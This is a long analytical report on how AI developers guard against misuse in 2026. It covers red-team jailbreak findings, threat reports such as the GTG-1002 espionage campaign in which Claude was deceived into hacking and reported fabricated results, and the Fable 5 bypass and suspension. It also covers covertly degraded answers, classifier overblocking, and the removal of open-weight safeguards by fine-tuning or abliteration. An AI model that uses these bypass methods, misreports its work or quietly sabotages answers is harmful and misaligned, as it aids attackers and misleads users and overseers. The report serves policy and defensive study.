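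The 2026 readings concern cyber misuse. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI spent six hours developing a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version of the safeguards.

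In the latest tests, on GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before the launch, the security company Penligent reports, citing OpenAI's system card. Some were found within hours, but there is no single time for the whole result. The jailbreaks kept working over long agentic tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

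OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, but human specialists still found more of them.

These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's result of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's experts tested the model before launch and could change their approach as they learned what it blocked. FAR.AI tested it after OpenAI had repaired the reported weaknesses, using 1,500 fixed prompts in ordinary chat. Together, the two tests suggest that the safety stack stops attacks assembled from public materials but not attacks by a skilled team that has a working day.

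Ten minutes, seven hours and six hours don't form a single trend, because the first two figures are for biology and the last is for cyber. Each figure also comes from one team's work on one system, and the team gains experience and better tools between tests. Six hours in cyber looks like progress if the ten minutes that Davies gave for other harmful content was typical of cyber in 2025, but his category was broader than cyber.

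The second *International AI Safety Report*, from early 2026, similarly concludes that, across the field, jailbreaking has become harder and layering safeguards makes systems more robust, but users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers.

### From the price of a bypass to deterrence

All these tests measure how much money, how many hours or how many attempts a bypass takes. The formula that Clymer and colleagues use for expected harm also depends on how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying, which none of the tests measured. A seven-hour delay might deter nearly everyone who is merely curious but hardly anyone who has spent months planning an attack.

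The prices look low compared with what a serious attacker could afford. Clymer and colleagues allow a novice up to $30,000, enough to run FAR.AI's average search on Grok 4.5 about 500 times. The lower bound for the strongest models, $14,200, also falls within that budget, but the true cost could be far higher. A novice would also need to know how to build and run the search, which may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

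If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and posts it online, everyone who copies it gets through in minutes until the developer finds out and repairs the stack. The harm then depends on how quickly jailbreaks spread and how quickly developers respond. A test that stops at the first success doesn't measure either of these.

The gap between companies also makes displacement easier. Timm and colleagues warn that if one model refuses to help a terrorist, the terrorist could look for another that will. Controlled trials can't show how often this happens, because the participants have a fixed target and, in Anthropic's case, a bounty that gives them a reason to keep trying.

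## What monitoring of live services has found

Unlike paid testers, who attack whichever model a developer gives them, real misusers choose their own goals and can switch to another model. Most public evidence about misusers comes from threat reports, in which a developer describes accounts it has caught and banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical of misuse.

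### From an alarm to an investigation

Some investigations begin with a classifier. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus. The project involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The classifier also blocked all the related exchanges, but investigators kept looking because a military institute was to carry out the work. They traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Someone who only counted blocked requests would have recorded a success and missed the platform.

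Investigators also look for links between accounts. One account had produced a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Its operator had logged in through the same proxies (relay servers that hide a user's location) as a group of accounts that were already banned. The account belonged to a reseller and had more than a dozen unrelated customers. Grouping accounts can also catch ordinary work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were writing software for attack drones, and eight of the nine had done nothing related to weapons.

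Some leads come from outsiders. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic also searches without tips, and recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

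Once investigators are confident, they usually ban the accounts and add what they learned to the automated checks. They may also warn victims, other developers or the authorities. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if it suspects they are reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

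The operators chose the targets and built a framework that connected Claude to standard security-testing tools. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, searched for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected login details and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes on work that had taken Claude one to four hours. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Claude also reported false results, such as login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

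Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. The ten days mentioned in the report followed detection, while investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they found them. By then some intrusions had succeeded. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams.

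Claude's trained refusals failed because the operators deceived it about the purpose of the work and each task looked legitimate on its own. Monitoring over a longer period eventually detected the sustained activity. Anthropic doesn't specify which check raised the alarm, but it improved its cyber classifiers after the campaign. Because Anthropic hosts Claude, it could also cut off the operators' access. A later layer caught what an earlier one had missed, as defence in depth intends, but the operators had already entered some organisations by then.

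Outsiders have little evidence they can use to check this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other defenders could compare with their own records. It gave no evidence for the attribution to China, and it based the 80 to 90 per cent figure on its own analysis of request volumes and timing. The company could also benefit commercially from the report's advice that security teams experiment with AI for defence. But a company inventing a story to promote its product would probably not have included the fabricated results.

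The September 2026 report drew similar doubts. The National (2026) quoted a user of X who complained that Anthropic makes claims "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them uncritically. The complaint fits the 2025 report better than most of the newer one, which lists technical indicators for several cyber cases. Microsoft had also published its own account of one method in the report, an attack on hotel Wi-Fi networks by a Russian espionage group. But for the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and most of the biological agents, because identifying working scientists could expose them to harm. That is a decent reason, but without those details readers have only Anthropic's account of these cases.

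### What the companies reported in 2026

Anthropic's September report covers seven categories: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the unauthorised copying of its models. The cyber cases show the clearest change since GTG-1002. One French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 European political organisations and related targets, broke into at least 14, and built a search engine for exposing the personal details of people linked to a political movement. Anthropic thinks that, until recently, such a campaign would have needed a team of skilled operators. None of the attacks in the report depended on a wholly new technique. Claude mainly replaced labour, which let people with few resources attack more targets at once.

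The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes similar gains by attackers, who used AI to scout targets, deceive people and develop malware faster. In May Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use this exploit widely, and Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented that.

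Unlike most model developers, Google also has an incident response business, Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group combines Mandiant's work with what it sees in Gemini. An investigator who starts from a break-in can find misuse that the model's developer never noticed, including misuse of another company's model. Google's next report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers both Gemini and other companies' tools, according to the summary on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page.

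OpenAI's cases this year are mostly scams and influence operations. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a fake dating service run from Cambodia and aimed at Indonesian men. The operators used ChatGPT for logos, advertising and messages to victims, and OpenAI estimated that they might be defrauding hundreds of people a month, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a larger scam network in the Cambodian town of Poipet and blocked new registrations.

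The February report also shows that a refusal may change little. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to polish status reports on the same campaign, which suggests that the campaign went ahead anyway. The wider operation had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and also used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

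Most influence operations in these reports reached few people. In August OpenAI banned Russian accounts promoting a fake research institute in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the accounts' audiences as relatively small. Anthropic found a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages across some 70 invented news sites. The articles drew hardly any response from real readers.

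OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes an exception. A Russian operation ran a fake think tank in Latin America, hired local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and seems to have prompted public comments from politicians in several countries. OpenAI rated it five on a six-point scale of impact, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. OpenAI could not confirm everything in the operators' internal reports. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, so even a complete record of their conversations would overstate what they achieved.

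A second operation in the same report placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under seven false names. OpenAI traced the operation to Iran. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, which suggests it had run for more than a year before OpenAI exposed it.

The companies give only partial figures for how many accounts they remove. CNA says OpenAI didn't disclose the number behind the two October operations. Anthropic gives figures for some cases, such as an Iranian malware developer who worked through 16 organisations on Claude's free service, and networks of thousands of false accounts that copied its models. These numbers depend heavily on how offenders divide their work between accounts, since a criminal who opens a new account every day adds about 30 to the monthly total without doing more harm than one who keeps the same account.

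### Help that users could not get elsewhere

Banned users could often have found the same help elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that most of the people the company caught were using AI to speed up existing work "rather than building new workflows around AI". Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) similarly describes the February cases as long-standing tactics with AI added.

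Anthropic tries to judge this "uplift" in each case by asking how much faster, wider or deeper Claude made the operation. A researcher abroad spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, and the company considers the weaker models' help mostly clerical. The orthopoxvirus applicant got more help from Claude Opus 5, which drafted the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers did not block this work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

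A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

These judgements come from reading conversations, which show what Claude contributed but not what the users would have managed without it. To measure uplift, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people who had only a search engine, an open-weight model or a hired programmer. They can't run that experiment on rocket builders in Yemen, so the estimates will probably remain informed guesses.

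### After the ban

The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of being banned and soon began using new identities. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through companies with zero data retention agreements.

The operator also changed the software to route biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them, which is direct evidence of displacement. Anthropic saw this only because the operator had used Claude to write much of the routing code, after describing the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals. The case shows that a reseller can move dozens of users to another model at once, without any of them having to look for it, though one case doesn't show how common this is.

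In other cases the ban came after Claude had done most of the work. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence agency a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on the agency's own machines with a local model, so the ban stopped further development but not the surveillance.

Attackers can also hide behind someone else's account by stealing an API key, the code that lets a company's software use a model. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and an affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks. In one ShinyHunters attack, the intruders used a single stolen login token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A safeguard would have had to work within minutes to protect that company, though investigators who take days to find an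 attacker can still limit the number of victims.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) lists the victims as her mother and half-brother at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Police found her dead at the school, where she had apparently killed herself.

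The monitoring had worked as designed up to that point. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it. They considered telling the police, but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which the company's rule required for a report. The law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI's conduct, cites the Wall Street Journal's reporting in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. According to that reporting, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

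According to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026), Van Rootselaar also evaded her ban with a second account, despite systems meant to stop banned users from returning. OpenAI discovered the account only after the police had released her name, and then gave it to them.

On 26 February OpenAI announced "immediate steps" in response. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president for global policy, said it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. OpenAI must have lowered its threshold, or at least begun to apply it more broadly. Canadian ministers had described a meeting with the company that week as "disappointing". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby,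 called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

A ban makes sense for someone who needs the model to do harm, such as a novice trying to make a weapon, but does much less to stop someone who can do harm without it. What the developer knows about the user may then matter more than cutting off their access, and OpenAI kept that knowledge to itself for eight months.

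A report in June might not have prevented the attack, because prevention also depended on what the police could lawfully have done and whether the risk would still have been visible months later. A lower threshold would also produce more false alarms, and an unnecessary police visit is worse than an unnecessary ban. To judge the new rule, the public would need to know how many users OpenAI refers to the police and how many of those referrals the police consider useful.

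### Estimating what monitoring misses

Threat reports show that developers catch some misuse, but not what share of it they catch. A rise in reported cases is as ambiguous as a rise in blocked requests, and it may also reflect the developer's decision to publish more.

The reports also lack a comparison group, which makes it hard to tell whether safeguards deter attackers. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards, while Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all appear in the cases. The safeguards may have driven attackers away, but fewer attackers had the chance to try Fable and Mythos, because they are newer and the general public can't use Mythos. Anthropic may also have missed attackers who did use them.

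Developers could estimate the missing number with a method that ecologists use to count animals, by comparing two separate searches. Suppose automated flags find $n_1$ misusers, outside tips find $n_2$, and $m$ people appear on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In an invented example, a developer finds 200 misusers through flags and 50 through tips, including 40 who were already flagged. The estimated total is 250, of whom the developer has found 210. If only 10 of the 50 had already been flagged, the estimate would rise to 1,000, of whom the developer would have found 240. The developer could truthfully announce more than 200 bans in a threat report in either case, although it would have missed about 40 misusers in the first and about 760 in the second. The method underestimates the total if both searches tend to find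 the same careless users, so developers should treat the result as a minimum.

A developer could also ask testers to open ordinary accounts and run simulated harmful projects without warning the monitoring team. The share of projects the team missed would give a miss rate for those kinds of project, and the dates of the bans would show how long detection takes. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 left out the detection time. For customers whose conversations the developer doesn't keep, such tests may be the only way to measure what monitoring misses.

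Anthropic's 30-day sweep may already have given it the data for a rough estimate. The company would need to publish how many of the roughly 35 research efforts broke its rules, and how many of those its routine monitoring had flagged before the sweep.

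## Claude Fable 5: a layered release suspended and restored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Outside researchers got past one of its safeguards within days of the launch, and a government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model before anyone had publicly confirmed any misuse.

### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic launched the same underlying model as two products. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to approved organisations in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had started that programme in April so that companies responsible for critical software could find and fix flaws in it before attackers found them. Under this form of trusted access, Anthropic picked the customers in consultation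 with the US government.

When one of Fable's classifiers flagged a request, the system usually passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The rate varied widely between users, because Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. The safeguards also affected outside testing, where Fable refused 9 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

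Many of these blocks were intentional. Anthropic set the classifiers to stop a band of requests it considered probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary should reach only material from this band. Anthropic also required all traffic, including traffic through cloud partners, to be kept for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

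Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI also found none in July using fixed prompts. But according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security that cites the Fable system card, the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. It therefore launched Fable knowing that skilled people could beat some of the layers, and had said publicly that it expected more jailbreaks.

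### A safeguard that users could not see

The system card also disclosed a restriction on people developing frontier AI models. If Fable detected such work, it still answered, but the system deliberately made the answer less useful without telling the user. The methods Anthropic listed, quoted by the software blogger Willison (2026), included rewriting the prompt and using "steering vectors", which change a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

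Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics who usually side with Anthropic on safety joined in, and that one called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff".

Hiding a safeguard can improve security, because an attacker who can't recognise a block has less to learn from. In February AISI had published an automated attack that improves its prompts just by learning which ones get through. But legitimate users can't recognise false positives either, so a programmer who gets a weak answer may build on it and has no reason to report an error. The small share of traffic affected also did little to reassure customers, since none of them could tell whether theirs was included.

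### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, which sells access to Claude and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable that week and found a bypass. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon notified Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on an unrelated call with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

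An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

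Willison was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. It stopped working at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the directive. Cloud-only delivery let Anthropic withdraw a widely used model in an evening. It also meant that anyone able to give Anthropic orders could have the model withdrawn as quickly. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive rested on "very shaky legal ground".

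The withdrawal was also far broader than the order required. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had known its users' nationalities. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government and Anthropic knew who would be using it.

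### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Amazon's researchers gave software to Fable that contained known flaws and flaws they had planted. Fable refused to look for security problems in the code but agreed to repair it, which involved finding at least some of them. The researchers then did several steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

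Administration officials described the workaround as much more dangerous, saying it gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem and said officials had given Anthropic no details.

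Other grievances probably contributed to the decision. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had used the bypass. The report did not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

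Anthropic called the finding narrow because it gave an attacker no special advantage. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Moussouris likewise considered the behaviour ordinary defensive work. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, though Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

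On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about what Amazon obtained. Its claims are specific enough for other companies to check, while the government published nothing to support its own. But Anthropic chose the models, ran the tests and picked the outside reviewer. Its first account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described a few minor, previously known flaws and did not mention the exploit code.

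If the software contained only easy flaws that any capable model would find, then the comparison with weaker models also would not show whether the same approach could lead Fable to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testing that would require much harder code. Amazon or the government may have run such a test, but neither has published a result.

The two sides also disagreed about what a layered release should achieve. Anthropic had promised that jailbreaks would be either narrow or very hard to find, and that monitoring would catch attackers who succeeded. One narrow bypass is compatible with that promise. Press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite suggest that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. The government did not apply this standard to OpenAI, which kept selling GPT-5.5 after AISI found a universal cyber jailbreak for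 it that spring.

An administration official told Axios that other models were less of a concern because they did not exceed Mythos's level. Tolerating fewer bypasses is reasonable when the model behind the safeguards is more dangerous. But nobody had specified beforehand how many bypasses were acceptable or who would decide, so Anthropic could not have known what would trigger a recall.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

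Soon after Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with partners in Project Glasswing. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four factors.

| Factor | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with other tools | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
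| Ease of weaponisation | Attackers need skilled prompting and many retries | It works within a try or two |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The scores add up to a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance if no quick fix is possible, but may not lower it.

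A jailbreak that adds no capability scores CJS-0, however easy it is to use. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding belongs there. Officials thought the capability gain was large, so they could accept the scale and still disagree with that score. The scale would at least have narrowed the dispute to the size of the gain, which both sides could test.

Anthropic illustrates the scoring with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

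This baseline makes sense for measuring how much danger one jailbreak adds, and it follows the same logic as Clymer and colleagues' formula, which compares risk with and without a model. But it also lowers the severity rating of a developer's jailbreaks whenever a competitor releases a capable model with poor safeguards. If every developer points to the others' models, each can conclude that it has little to fix, even though attackers have more help than before. A government responsible for the total risk would have good reason to use a different baseline.

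CNAS had proposed its own four factors on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. One of them, which Anthropic's draft does not score separately, is depth: whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long autonomous task. CNAS also proposed that US agencies receive the reports, reproduce each attack and try it on several companies' models, so that developers would not be grading jailbreaks of their own models.

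Anthropic also opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable. Researchers aren't paid for their reports, but they don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and may tell other affected developers, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Amazon's researchers had a way to reach Anthropic in June, so the channel would mainly help people with fewer connections.

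### The repair and its price

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how often the classifier would stop an attacker who varied that technique.

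Fable passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. A user may therefore still get help, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. If Anthropic was right about the severity, the repair removed very little risk and mainly served to end the suspension. The repair would matter more if officials were right that the technique led to stronger capabilities.

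Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish a rate. Moussouris had predicted this kind of damage because defenders constantly ask models to repair code. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the relaunch, users complained of tighter limits on coding and blocks on basic biology questions.

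Anthropic later loosened several of the restrictions. It rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut the number of requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked.

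The next version, Fable 5.1, came out in September with 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to a change in the rules, which now let users look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits. Permitting more reduces false positives even if the classifier has become no better at telling attackers from defenders. With this change, about three months after the suspension, Anthropic openly allowed much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get.

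Anthropic also loosened its retention rule. Until it could offer a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any records being kept. In June it had cited 30-day retention as part of its defence in depth.

### Why the suspension was not an experiment

The people known to have bypassed Fable's safeguards were testers, and Fable had been public for only three days, too short a time to establish a normal rate of misuse.

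Researchers could compare cyberattacks before, during and after the suspension, but this would not isolate the effect of the safeguards, because Anthropic withdrew the model and its safeguards together. A fall in attacks during those weeks would suggest that Fable had been helping attackers despite its safeguards, while no change could mean that the safeguards had worked or that attackers had used other models. Many break-ins are also discovered weeks or months later, which would make it harder to tell which ones happened during the suspension.

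To estimate how much misuse the safeguards prevented, researchers would need a comparison group of similar users who had the same model without the safeguards. Mythos 5's users were the closest to such a group, but Anthropic had chosen them because it trusted them, so a low rate of misuse among them would mostly reflect that selection.

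## Hosted and downloadable models compared

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because every copy ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it. Open-weight models therefore show which parts of a safety stack remain without cloud-only delivery, although they also differ from hosted models in other ways, such as how much their developers spend on safeguards.

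### What ends when the weights are public

A company that publishes a model's weights can also host the model itself, and on that version it can still run classifiers, keep logs, ban users, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. Other hosts can add their own classifiers. But nobody can apply these measures to every copy, a loss that AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes as permanent. If the developer later finds a jailbreak, it can publish a corrected version, but people who want to misuse the model can keep the old one.

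A developer without logs may never learn that its model was misused. Anthropic found the biology cases in its September report partly because it hosts Claude, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out. If the same scientists had run a downloaded model on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no conversations to read.

A downloadable model comes with only the safeguards in its weights, which are the refusals it has learned and any gaps in its knowledge of dangerous subjects.

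### Whose cloud it is

A developer has the most control over a model when it runs the model on its own servers, where only its promises to customers, such as zero data retention, limit what it can see. On a partner's cloud, the developer also depends on the partner's records and sign-up rules. The Hacker News reported in *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) that a resale service called Poison Claude pooled accounts that claimed free credit from Amazon's cloud business. In effect, Anthropic was relying on Amazon's rules about who can open an account as one of its safeguards.

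A government cloud consists of data centres that a provider reserves for public bodies. The customer usually decides who can log in and who can read the traffic, so the developer's access depends on the contract. The Department of War used Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms, and Anthropic could not read the prompts or shut the model down.

Classified work is normally done on isolated networks, which have no connection to the public internet. Classifiers can run there, but their alerts stay inside unless someone with permission takes them out. Someone with permission also has to bring updates in, and the developer can't switch anything off remotely. TechSpot reports that under the Department's agreements of May 2026, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply computing as well as models, so OpenAI's models may well run on machines that neither OpenAI nor the Department owns.

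OpenAI's term "cloud-only" could describe any of these arrangements. On an isolated network, a hosted model gives its developer little more oversight than a downloaded one, unless the contract provides for more. The main difference is that the customer normally can't retrain the hosted model or pass its file on.

### Removing safeguards from open weights

A small amount of further training can remove a model's learned refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites work by AISI in which a few dozen training examples removed a model's safeguards within minutes. "Abliteration" alters a model so that it stops refusing requests, whether harmful or not. Most users don't need to do this themselves, because the model-sharing platform Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News. Such models are therefore easy to find, but the figure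 doesn't measure how many people use them for harm.

Some open-weight models hardly need altering. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, helped to develop exploits without objecting when AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it.

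The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open models that people run on internet-connected computers. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report, says they found hundreds of cases where someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. They could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5 per cent of these could enable harmful activity. The study covered only machines visible from the internet, so it would have missed models that careful criminals kept hidden.

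Hosted models can have the same weakness if the developer sells fine-tuning. Gomes describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. That model is long out of date, but any developer that lets customers retrain a model gives up some of the control that cloud-only delivery provides. The developer can still screen the training examples and run classifiers on the retrained model's answers, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do.

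### Deep Ignorance

Retraining works so quickly because a model trained to refuse usually still has the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning it in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons.

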